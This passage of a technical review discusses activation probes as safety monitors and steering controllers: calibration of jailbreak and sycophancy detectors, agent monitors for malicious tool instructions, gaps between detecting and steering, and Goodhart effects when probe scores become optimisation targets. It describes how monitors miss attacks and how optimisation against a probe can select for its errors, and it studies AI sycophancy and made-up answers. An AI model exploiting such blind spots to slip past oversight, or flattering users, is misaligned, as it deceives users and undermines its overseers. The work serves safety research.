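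The correction can also reverse the direction of a probe's error. Suppose that 80% of the conversations scoring 0.6 in balanced test data are high-stakes. The probe then underestimates how likely these conversations are to be high-stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly did. If only 5% of real conversations are high-stakes, about 17% of those scoring 0.6 will be, so the same score is far too high.

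Rarity has a similar effect on corrections triggered by a threshold. If 1% of 10,000 answers are sycophantic, a probe with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 90 of the 100 sycophantic answers and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. So only 90 of the 585 corrections, or 15%, apply to sycophantic answers. Raising that share to half would require a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. If the rate rose to 15%, as it did after the worst update Shire and Kim tested, the share would fall to 6%.

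All this assumes label shift, in which positives become rarer or more common but the examples within each class look the same as before. The false-positive rate at a given threshold then doesn't change. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance when users ask about new topics, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. The standard remedy is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, which works only if the calibration data contain such examples. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* points out that the failure of one weighting method doesn't prove that the labels have changed meaning, since the estimated weights may be bad.

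### Thresholds set on tidy prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how thresholds set on curated prompts perform on prompts from real users. They trained linear probes to detect jailbreaks in four chat models and set the thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training. They then applied the probes to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages people sent to chatbots. They also reset the thresholds using ToxicChat prompts. Detection rates in the table are averaged over 12 families of jailbreak.

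| Model | Harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged | Harmless WildChat prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 77% | 40% |

The false-positive rate was two to five times what the developer would have expected. Resetting the thresholds brought it back to around 5% on ToxicChat but lowered detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. The high detection in the fourth column therefore came partly from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

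One reason for the mismatch is that the probes' harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts. The probes had learned to give prompts in that style low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts in other styles. Because the threshold was set with only 200 prompts, chance could explain a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but every figure in the table's two false-positive columns is higher. Thresholds set on one collection of real messages transferred better to the other, though not exactly.

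Average detection rates can also hide almost complete failures. One family of jailbreaks adds a string of text found by automated search. On Llama-2, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.88 for this family, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the ToxicChat threshold. This can happen when the attacks have similar scores. For example, if every attack scored higher than 88% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 12%, the AUROC would be 0.88, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch no attacks. Clustered scores also make detection very sensitive to the threshold. Another detector on the same model caught 11% of this family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%.

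These probes would serve as alarms, but a probe that switches an edit on and off has the same problem. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe triggers an edit meant to stop a model from reciting its training data. In the Pile, a large collection of text, 10% of tokens exceeded the probe's threshold. The share was also about 10% on new text from the Pile, but it was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions. The paper adds that edits change the hidden states that follow them, so a threshold that suits unedited text may not suit the text that a controller produces.

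Some probes transfer better. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model confuses which item in its prompt goes with which. In all six models tested, a probe trained once detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. That comparison doesn't test a fixed threshold, but the paper's correction method doesn't need one, because it edits the hidden state only when the probe's answer differs from the model's. The method raised accuracy in all eight models it was tried on. Where a probe can read out a specific answer, comparing answers avoids part of the calibration problem.

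### How many examples a threshold needs

Gao's study of alarms for agents distinguishes two reasons a threshold may miss its target. The developer may have had too few examples to set it, or the new cases may differ from those examples.

To see how many examples are enough, suppose the developer uses the strictest rule the data allow and puts the threshold at the highest score among n safe cases. Let t be the score that a fraction α of all safe cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all n cases happened to score at or below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent the probability is (1 − α)^n. To keep this risk at 5% or less,

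(1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| Target false-positive rate α | Safe cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

One of Gao's tests, in which an agent works in a web browser, had only 23 independent safe cases. With so few, the threshold would have an 8.9% risk of exceeding a 10% false-positive rate and a 31% risk of exceeding 5%. Gao's system therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

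The minimum number of cases is harder to reach than it looks, because ten attempts at the same task count as one case. Reaching it also doesn't guarantee that unsafe cases will be detected, since a threshold above every safe score may also be above most unsafe scores.

Having enough examples to set a threshold doesn't help if the new cases differ from them. For the agents that faced malicious instructions in a tool's output, Gao used 100 safe cases to choose a threshold that should have kept false alarms below 10% with 95% confidence. On the test data, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.67%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a rate this high would have had a probability of about 0.2%. A monitor that used only the visible text flagged 15 of the 75, so the cause can't be specific to hidden states.

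Gao's other two tests had better results. A probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request flagged 8.7% of the requests the model went on to answer, at a threshold meant to flag 10%. On McKenzie and colleagues' task, the corresponding figure was 2.0%. Thresholds sometimes transfer, but a developer can't tell from the calibration data alone whether theirs will.

AUROC can also be a poor guide to choosing between refusal probes. When Gao trained a version of the probe to separate the classes specifically at low false-positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught more refusals (81% against 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse, so the example shows only that AUROC and performance at a given threshold can disagree.

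### A floor set in English

Activation capping raises a model's projection on the Assistant Axis whenever it falls below a floor. Lu and colleagues set that floor using English conversations. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) tests whether it suits other languages.

They translated a sample of the original role prompts and questions into 30 languages and recorded the hidden states of Qwen3-32B. For each language, they averaged the states from the model's default behaviour, with no role to play, and measured where the average fell along the English axis. They compared this position with the English floor in the eight layers where Lu and colleagues applied capping to this model.

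Only the English default was above the floor. The other 30 were below it, and languages with less text on the web tended to be furthest below. Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but did not run capping in the other languages. The capping formula implies that it would push the average default answer in each of them up towards the English floor. Capping would therefore leave the average English answer alone but apply a nearly constant push in the other languages, which measurement was supposed to prevent.

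The effect of this push on the answers depends on why the readings are lower. If the model is as much in its Assistant character in Swahili as in English, the lower reading is a bias in the sensor and the push is unnecessary. If the model is closer to playing a role in Swahili, the push might help. Yoo and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because other research has found that jailbreaks succeed more often in languages with less training data. They also tried ordinary steering in nine languages on prompts that told the model to play an amoral character. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%. Deciding between the explanations would require comparing the model's behaviour in two languages at the same reading.

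Both the position and the direction of the axis differ between languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for the Swahili axis to 0.91 for the Spanish one, while two English axes from separate runs had a similarity of 0.97. Setting a new floor for each language would therefore correct only part of the mismatch. Some of the difference may come from the method, because no native speaker checked the machine translations and a language model decided which answers counted as role-play.

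### Resetting the threshold

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold again, which can take little work after a model update. Without labeling any new data, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons, mostly updates from base to chat models, the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

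Stored prompts work when the model has changed but its users are the same. For new users, the developer needs new examples and someone to confirm that they are harmless. Recalibrating the probabilities takes more work because it also requires positive examples. If 1% of answers are sycophantic, a developer has to label about 5,000 randomly chosen answers to find 50 sycophantic ones. Labelling mostly high-scoring answers finds them faster, but the developer must then correct for the non-random sample.

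If the ranking has become worse, only retraining will help, but it may not need many examples. McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved noticeably after further training on 32 labelled conversations from the new setting.

Recalibrating a threshold locally can hide real differences in the model's behaviour, which matters particularly for controllers. Lu and colleagues set their floor at the 25th percentile of sample projections. If a developer recomputes the floor in every language, it will be lower wherever the model's persona is weaker, and capping will leave uncorrected some behaviour that it would correct in English. Likewise, a sycophancy threshold set to flag 5% of answers in every market would hide that the model flatters users more in some of them. To avoid this, the developer has to tie the threshold to judgements of the model's behaviour instead of to the local distribution of scores.

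### Watching for drift and knowing when to abstain

A developer can look for changes in the scores before paying for labels. After each model update, Shire and Kim's check takes the average and standard deviation of the scores on stored harmless prompts, assumes a bell curve, and estimates the share above the threshold. It gives a warning if the estimate has at least doubled or halved. They tested it on many layers of the models in the first group of updates, and it gave a warning in 92% of the cases where the false-positive rate had really changed that much and no warning in 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 2% of the changes. A general statistical test for any difference in the scores detected more of the changes than the bell-curve estimate, but it also gave a warning in almost half the cases where the change was harmless.

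A developer can't detect a change in users from stored prompts and has to monitor live traffic, which is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the probe flags 5.85% of all answers. If this rises to 10%, sycophancy could have become more common, going from 1% to 5.9% of answers, or the false-positive rate could have risen from 5% to 9.2%. The developer should improve the model in the first case and move the threshold in the second. Reading 20 flagged answers would usually be enough to tell which has happened, because 53% of flagged answers would be sycophantic in the first case and only 9% in the second.

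A running controller makes drift harder to see because it pulls readings towards the setpoint. Readings taken after the edit will therefore look normal whatever happens to users. Readings taken before the edit are better, but they still reflect edits made at earlier tokens. Leaving a small random share of conversations unsteered gives the cleanest comparison.

The controller can also abstain when an input looks unlike its calibration data, for instance when the hidden state is unusually far from all the calibration examples. This requires no labels from the new setting, but it needs a second threshold for what counts as unfamiliar, and that threshold can be wrong too. The false warnings of the general statistical test suggest that many unfamiliar inputs would still get good readings. Abstaining also requires a fallback. An alarm system can send the conversation to a full check, but a controller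 without one can only leave the answer unedited. If the unfamiliar inputs are mostly in Swahili, Swahili speakers get no correction, which is better than a wrong correction but doesn't solve the problem.

### Evidence that a threshold transfers

To test a threshold, a developer should fix it in advance, apply it to labelled examples from the new setting, and report both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. The sample has to be large enough to estimate both rates precisely. If the probe flags 15 of 300 honest answers, the observed false-positive rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. If it catches 45 of 50 sycophantic answers, the plausible range for the detection rate is 78% to 97%.

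The developer should also report the rates separately for each language and kind of task. In Gao's agent tests, the text-based monitor at its stricter threshold flagged under 3% of safe cases overall, but 14% of those involving the workplace chat program Slack. The 14% was only two flagged cases, so the difference may be due to chance, but it isn't visible in the overall rate.

A probe that sets the size of an edit has to pass a harder test, because the developer needs to know how the behaviour varies across the whole range of readings. The developer can check this by collecting answers at several readings in both the old and the new setting, and having judges who can't see the readings rate them for the behaviour. If answers with the same reading get similar ratings in both settings, the setpoint has kept its meaning. The developer then has to repeat the comparison with the controller running,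 since its edits may produce hidden states that didn't occur while the model generated either set of answers.

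## Whether the direction that reads a concept also changes it

A sycophancy probe can measure the right concept and stay calibrated in every setting, yet be of little use for changing the model. RAPTOR, target steering and activation capping all push the hidden state along the direction they use to detect a concept, so they rely on the assumption that this direction also controls it. Measuring detection accuracy can't test that assumption, because control depends on how the later layers use the hidden state.

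### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

In the earlier two-entry example, the first entry rose with both the concept and formality, and the second rose with formality alone. The mean-difference direction was (1, 0), while the covariance-corrected probe had weights (1, −0.8), which subtracted the formality.

Subtracting formality helps in reading the concept but not in steering with it. An edit along (1, −0.8) raises the first entry and lowers the second, so it adds the concept but also makes the text less formal. The two entries normally rise and fall together, so the edit also produces hidden states that seldom occur otherwise. An edit of length 1 in this direction raises the first entry by only 0.78, compared with 1 for an edit along the mean difference.

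*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* describes the general pattern. A corrected probe is a filter that separates the concept from other variation, while the mean difference is the average change in the hidden state when the concept is present. Multiplying the probe's weights w by the covariance matrix Σ gives a vector in the same direction as the mean difference. In the example, Σw = (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along (1, 0).

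Later layers also respond to some directions far more than to others. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out how much a small push v raises the total probability of the tokens that express a concept. The change is approximately

σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Jv is the change that the push makes to each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ_p and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

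Shafran and Geva name three factors. Capacity is how strongly the push affects the output. Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept. Alignment is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

Suppose that "sorry" is the only refusal token and has a probability of 0.2. A push that raises its logit by a small amount ε raises its probability by 0.2 × 0.8 × ε, or 0.16ε. If "sorry" starts at a probability of 0.01, the same push adds only 0.0099ε. If "sorry" starts at 0.2 but the push instead raises the logit of "sure", which has a probability of 0.5, the probability of "sorry" falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × ε, or 0.1ε.

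In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the total. Shafran and Geva then pushed hidden states along mean-difference directions for 50 concepts. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the push suppressed the concept. The most effective direction also depended on the context. In most of the models, the best directions for one concept in two contexts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2.

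The effect of an edit on behaviour, g in the simple feedback model, can therefore change from one token to the next, and can even change sign. But the formula counts tokens, so it suits concepts with a characteristic vocabulary. A list of tokens would capture flattery better than it would capture agreement with a false claim.

### Code fences and invented countries

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared two behaviours in Gemma 2-2B, a small chat model from Google. One direction both reads and changes the first behaviour, but they found no such direction for the second.

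The first behaviour was output format. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the output weights for the fence from those for an opening brace, and the resulting direction separated fenced from unfenced answers. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer and left the content correct, although the edit was only 0.6% as long as the hidden state. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

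The second behaviour was making up answers. The researchers asked the model about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

To find out why, they built a refusal direction from the output weights by contrasting words that open a refusal, such as "cannot", with words that open an answer, such as "Yes". They built a detection direction the same way, contrasting cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 (an angle of about 83°), compared with the roughly 0.02 that is typical of unrelated directions in a space of this size. Some of the similarity may come from the word lists, since both directions favour "I" over "The".

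Steering along this detection direction partly worked, despite the paper's title. It reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model still answered all 50 real questions. Steering failed with a second detector, the mean difference between hidden states for invented and real things. This detector also separated the groups perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and steering along it made the model refuse less often.

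Galeone and colleagues then rotated the word-based detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction and tested the rotated direction on new questions. It keeps 97% of the detection direction and adds 26% of the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it.

| Questions | Refused without steering | Refused with rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious inventions, such as the capital of Karvistan (30) | 40% | 73% |
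| Plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora (30) | 13% | 60% |
| Real things (55) | 0% | 2% |

The steering worked, but the rotation may not be the reason, because this test did not include the unrotated direction. In an earlier comparison on 20 questions about invented things, the model refused 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between detection and control directions predicts which behaviours a developer can steer, and they warn against using it that way. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they compared, yet Llama 3.2-1B refused every question about invented things while Gemma answered most of them. A format detector built from hidden states was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that reliably removed the fences. The two perfect detectors of invented things had a cosine of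 only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the control direction.

One suggested test is whether the direction that steers a model also detects the concept. The direction that steered format also detected it, with an AUROC of about 1, but the refusal direction detected invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

A feedback controller can read along one direction and steer along another. It helps if the two are nearly perpendicular (a cosine near zero), because an edit then hardly changes the reading directly (the effect c in the feedback model), and a change in the reading is better evidence that something else has changed. The developer still has to find a direction that steers and make sure that it steers the right way.

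### Comparing directions at equal cost

A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison of steering directions has to hold the damage constant. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* does this by fixing how much each edit changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences. It compares a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A small λ corrects strongly for covariance, which helps detection. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. The paper measures λ in units of τ, the average variance of an entry within a class.

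In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, probes for truthfulness and sentiment worked best with λ between about τ and 3τ, where their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the model's preference towards true answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

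A sweep across ten layers of each model gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept: the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes were. But the mean difference itself didn't always steer best. For sentiment, a direction between the mean difference and the best probe steered 27% to 56% better, while the best probe did about as well as the mean difference. The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the probe read the same texts that the researchers steered.

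A simple formula predicted much of this. It takes the cosine between a direction and the mean difference, then multiplies it by how much harder one can push along that direction than along the mean difference for the same damage. Near the probe end of the family, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46 and the allowed pushes were 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, so the predicted effect was well below that of the mean difference. Across the family, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. Galeone and colleagues warn about comparing different behaviours, while the formula compares directions for one concept in one model, so these results don't contradict theirs. The steering effects here are also measured as changes in the probabilities of given words and answers, not by rating text that the model wrote.

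In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) scored written answers and found that some probe directions steer well. They gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from a developer and a user, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain prose. The model nearly always obeyed the user. They trained probes to predict which side would win, then steered the model towards obeying the developer at layer 12 on four kinds of conflict. A program checked which instruction each answer followed, and the scores count only answers that passed a quality filter.

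| Steering direction | Answers that followed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Logistic probe for one kind of conflict, strength 5 | 11–26% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 40% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53% |
| Covariance-corrected mean difference | 16% |

The covariance-corrected direction separated the outcomes best but barely steered the model. Averaging the probes probably helped because each had also learned features specific to one conflict, such as words associated with JSON, and these partly cancel out. Steering with the average still had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side. The researchers did not steer along the plain mean difference, so their results don't show whether the averaged probes would steer better.

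Setting the projection along the averaged direction to a target, as a controller would, gave nearly the same best result (52%) as adding a fixed vector. A developer can therefore use a probe direction in a target-based rule, but only after checking that the direction steers the model.

### Choosing a layer

Developers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate, but accuracy can be a poor guide because it often varies little between layers. In the sweep just described, the best sentiment probes for LLaMA-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.979 at layer 12 and 0.977 at layer 16, yet a mean-difference push of the same relative size had 2.4 times as much effect at layer 16. Part of that difference may come from a more disruptive edit at layer 16, because the sweep did not hold damage equal between layers.

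In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of layer in three models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound or images read emotion in text best at the last of 28 layers. A separate emotion classifier scored the joy in the model's text from 0 to 1. Steering towards joy at the last layer raised this score by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

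The paper describes this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares edits at four layers with an edit at one. A single edit at layer 18 raised the score by 0.15. With only 30 prompts, the uncertainty ranges for layer 18 and the last layer overlap, and both include zero. Across the three models, the best steering layer was between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best reading layer ranged from 29% to 100%. In one model, the best reading layer came before the best steering layer, the reverse of the usual order.

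A weak effect at the last layer makes sense, because no later layer processes the edit. The edit can influence the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model picks. A controller can avoid this limit by steering at a middle layer and reading at a later one. But the layers in between then process the edit before it reaches the probe, so its direct effect on the reading is no longer simply w·v, and the developer has to measure it.

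### Corrections that need a missing fact

The most negative steering result comes from Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*. They put 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict wrong answers. They then steered each model along the corresponding mean-difference direction, at one layer and at the last token before the answer, using six strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

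The experiment is a weak test of whether good detectors can steer a model. The probes were poor, with a best AUROC of 0.58 to 0.73 depending on the model. It is also surprising that steering corrected no answers, since almost any disturbance should turn a few wrong answers into right ones by chance. Roy and colleagues report only corrections, so it isn't clear whether the edits changed the answers at all. Steering at a single token doesn't by itself explain the failure, because Zhu and Zhu found that brief edits can control refusal and sentiment.

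A bigger problem is that steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. Getting it to admit that it doesn't know is more realistic. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested this with 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. It sorted wrong answers by whether the model repeated them when asked several times, then steered the model towards "I don't know".

| Change in "I don't know" answers, percentage points | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
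|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Answers that were correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering rarely corrected the model's wrong answers, even on questions the model had answered correctly in at least one other attempt. On those questions, it corrected 3% to 11% of the errors, while a random push of equal cost corrected 6% to 9%.

The paper also used a probe to flag which questions to steer, then steered those along the mean difference. In LLaMA, this cut the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In Qwen, the loss fell from 3 points to 0.8, with 84% of the gain kept. In Gemma, there was little loss to avoid. At equal loss of correct answers, steering only the flagged questions produced more admissions of ignorance in all three models.

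This is direct evidence that a probe can be a useful sensor without supplying the steering direction. The benefit may not require a probe, since a switch based on the model's uncertainty about its first token did better than the probe in some models and worse in others.

### Probes built to steer

Shafran and Geva used their analysis to build probes that steer better, which they call causal probes. For each concept, they found the 128 directions to which the model's output was most sensitive on average. They then trained a linear probe as usual but projected its weights back onto those directions after every training step.

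The restriction reduced accuracy slightly, with a median of 90.4% for causal probes and 93.8% for ordinary ones. In the steering test, the models continued neutral openings, and a language model rated the text for the concept and for fluency. The median combined score rose by 118% in Gemma-2-9B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Mistral-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B.

These results suggest that detection and control are not inherently separate. Much of an ordinary probe's weakness at steering comes from weights on directions that mostly have little effect on later layers, and the probe can detect the concept nearly as well without them. But causal probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which is far easier to compute. They are most useful when a developer wants one direction that both detects and steers reasonably well. In a controller, however, every edit along that direction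 also directly changes the probe's reading.

### Adding, removing and refitting

Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding it where the behaviour is absent, to see whether the behaviour appears (sufficiency), and by removing it where the behaviour is present, to see whether the behaviour stops (necessity). Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passed both tests.

A sufficiency test needs random directions of the same length for comparison, because a large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes. In the PopQA study, a random push raised LLaMA's "I don't know" answers among uncertain errors by 7 points, so the 44-point rise from the mean-difference direction includes a small effect unrelated to the concept.

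Necessity tests are easier to misinterpret because a model may represent a concept along several directions. The two-entry example shows what happens when a researcher removes a direction, then tests the old probe and trains a new one.

| Direction removed | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected probe, (1, −0.8) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

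In each row, the old probe is the one whose direction the researcher removed. It always falls to guessing, because its reading is now the same for every example. This seems to show that the concept has gone. But removing the corrected probe's direction leaves the class averages 1.25 apart, and a new probe can use that difference. Removing a direction v of length 1 leaves a difference between the averages of

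Δ − (v·Δ)v, where Δ = μ₊ − μ₋

which is zero only if v points along the mean difference. Once the averages coincide, training a linear probe on those examples gives it no reason to use the hidden state at all. A nonlinear probe might still succeed.

Refitting therefore affects how to interpret a failed necessity test. Suppose a researcher removes a sycophancy probe's direction and the model stays just as sycophantic. If a new probe trained on the remaining activations can't detect sycophancy, the model probably doesn't depend on a linear representation of it at that layer. If the new probe detects it easily, later layers may be using what remains, and the researcher can conclude only that the model doesn't need the removed direction to be sycophantic.

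Galeone and colleagues' removal test has this problem. Removing the detection component from the hidden state for the Norlandia question hardly changed the model's next-token prediction. But most of the information was probably still available, because they had already found two perfect detectors that were almost perpendicular to each other. Such information can clearly affect the output in other models, since Llama 3.2-1B refused questions about invented things but answered questions about real ones.

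A successful removal can also mislead if the direction carries more than the concept, as Frank's political direction did.

### Scoring behaviour without the probe

The decisive test for a controller is whether the edit is sufficient to increase or decrease the behavior, whichever the controller needs, across the range where it will be used. A developer who wants less sycophancy has to show that the edit reduces it, since an edit that makes a model more sycophantic may not work in reverse. The edit also has to work on both slightly and extremely sycophantic answers, because its effect depends on the context.

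A rule like RAPTOR's always brings the probe's reading to its target, so something other than the probe must score the results. This could be human raters, a program that checks the answers, or a judge model given only the text. The developer should compare the controller's direction with the mean difference and with random directions, each degrading ordinary text by the same amount. If the reading improves but the independent score doesn't, the controller is mostly changing the reading.

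Independent scores can be wrong too. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, 28% of answers seemed to follow the developer, about twice the rate without steering, but 98% of the outputs were repetition loops, so they added the quality filter. In another case, the developer asked for the present tense and the user for the past. The steered model wrote in the future tense, and the checking program passed the answer because it contained few past-tense verbs. The researchers found this error by reading the answers.

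The test also needs enough answers. If steering reduces sycophantic answers from 40% to 25%, the margin of error on that 15-point drop is about 13 points with 100 answers per condition and about 6 points with 400. A developer checking whether the edit works equally well in coding help and in conversations about personal problems needs that many answers per condition in each setting.

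## Whether a probe stays valid once it becomes a target

Most of the tests so far applied probes to outputs that nobody had chosen for their readings. Training changes that. If a developer rewards a model for low readings on a sycophancy probe, or generates many answers and keeps the one with the lowest reading, the surviving answers are the ones that score best. Some score well because they are candid, and others because the probe is wrong about them. (Controllers that edit hidden states during an answer also treat the reading as a target, but they leave the model's weights alone.)

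This is a case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Choosing the best of many answers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy:

M = G + ξ

For a sycophancy probe, let M be the reading with its sign reversed, so that high scores are good. Then M = G + ξ, where G is how candid the answer is and ξ is the effect of everything else on the reading. Suppose one answer has G = 2 and ξ = 0, while another has G = 1 and ξ = 1.5. The second answer is less candid, but choosing the answer with the higher M selects it, because it scores 2.5 and the first scores 2.

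The more answers the developer compares, the more likely one is to have a large discrepancy. How much this matters depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In the table, candour follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Probe A's discrepancy also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Probe B is exactly right about 99% of answers, but the other 1% have some quirk that raises their scores by a large amount. The size of this increase varies so much between answers that it outweighs any difference in candour.

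| Answers compared | Probe A: candour of the winner | Probe A: discrepancy of the winner | Probe B: chance that the winner is an error | Probe B: candour of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 32 | 1.85 | 0.46 | 28% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.72 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

With probe A, a fifth of the highest-scoring answer's score is always error, but candour keeps improving as the number of answers grows. With probe B, candour stops improving at somewhere between 20 and 30 answers, and with 1,000 answers the developer's choice is no better than random. Yet probe B would have the higher AUROC on ordinary test data, where a set of 300 answers would contain only about three of its errors.

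El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general results about selecting options by a measure, assuming that the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, stricter selection eventually stops improving the goal, which they call weak Goodhart. If the discrepancy follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the goal rises at first and then falls back to the average of unselected options, which they call strong Goodhart.

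They also suggest a rough rule for heavy-tailed discrepancies. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the developer can keep as little as the top 14%. Choosing the best of 32 answers keeps the top 3%, which by this rule would require a correlation of 0.9995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. With normal distributions, the goal still improves without limit, provided that it varies more than the discrepancy. But in a heavy-tailed example where large discrepancies are more likely when the goal is low, selection drives the goal to its minimum instead of back to its average. A sycophancy probe would resemble this example if it made its largest errors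 on the most sycophantic answers.

Choosing among 32 answers can only find errors that the model already makes occasionally, while training makes whatever scored well more common in the next round.

### A probe penalty for sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested the milder of these two kinds of pressure. They started from a reward model, a language model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer, and which they then use to score another model's answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model can favour sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe on the reward model's own hidden states and subtracted its score:

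R̂(t) = R(t) − λS(t)

R is the original reward for the text t, S is the probe's raw sycophancy reading, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 3 and a sycophancy score of 2, and a candid one has 2.5 and −1. With λ = 0.5, their new rewards (R − λS) are 2 and 3, so the candid answer now has the higher reward.

The probe's labelled examples, about 400 in all, included film reviews on which the user was sometimes right, so that the probe would not simply penalise agreement. The researchers set λ so that, across 32 answers about the same poem, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward.

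OpenChat-3.5 then commented on 300 poems after the user had claimed to like the poem, claimed to dislike it, or given no opinion. For each poem, the researchers kept the best of up to 32 comments. They had GPT-4 compare the comments, and measured sycophancy as how much more often the comments became warmer when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers chose from more comments, sycophancy rose under the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but fell under the reward with the penalty.

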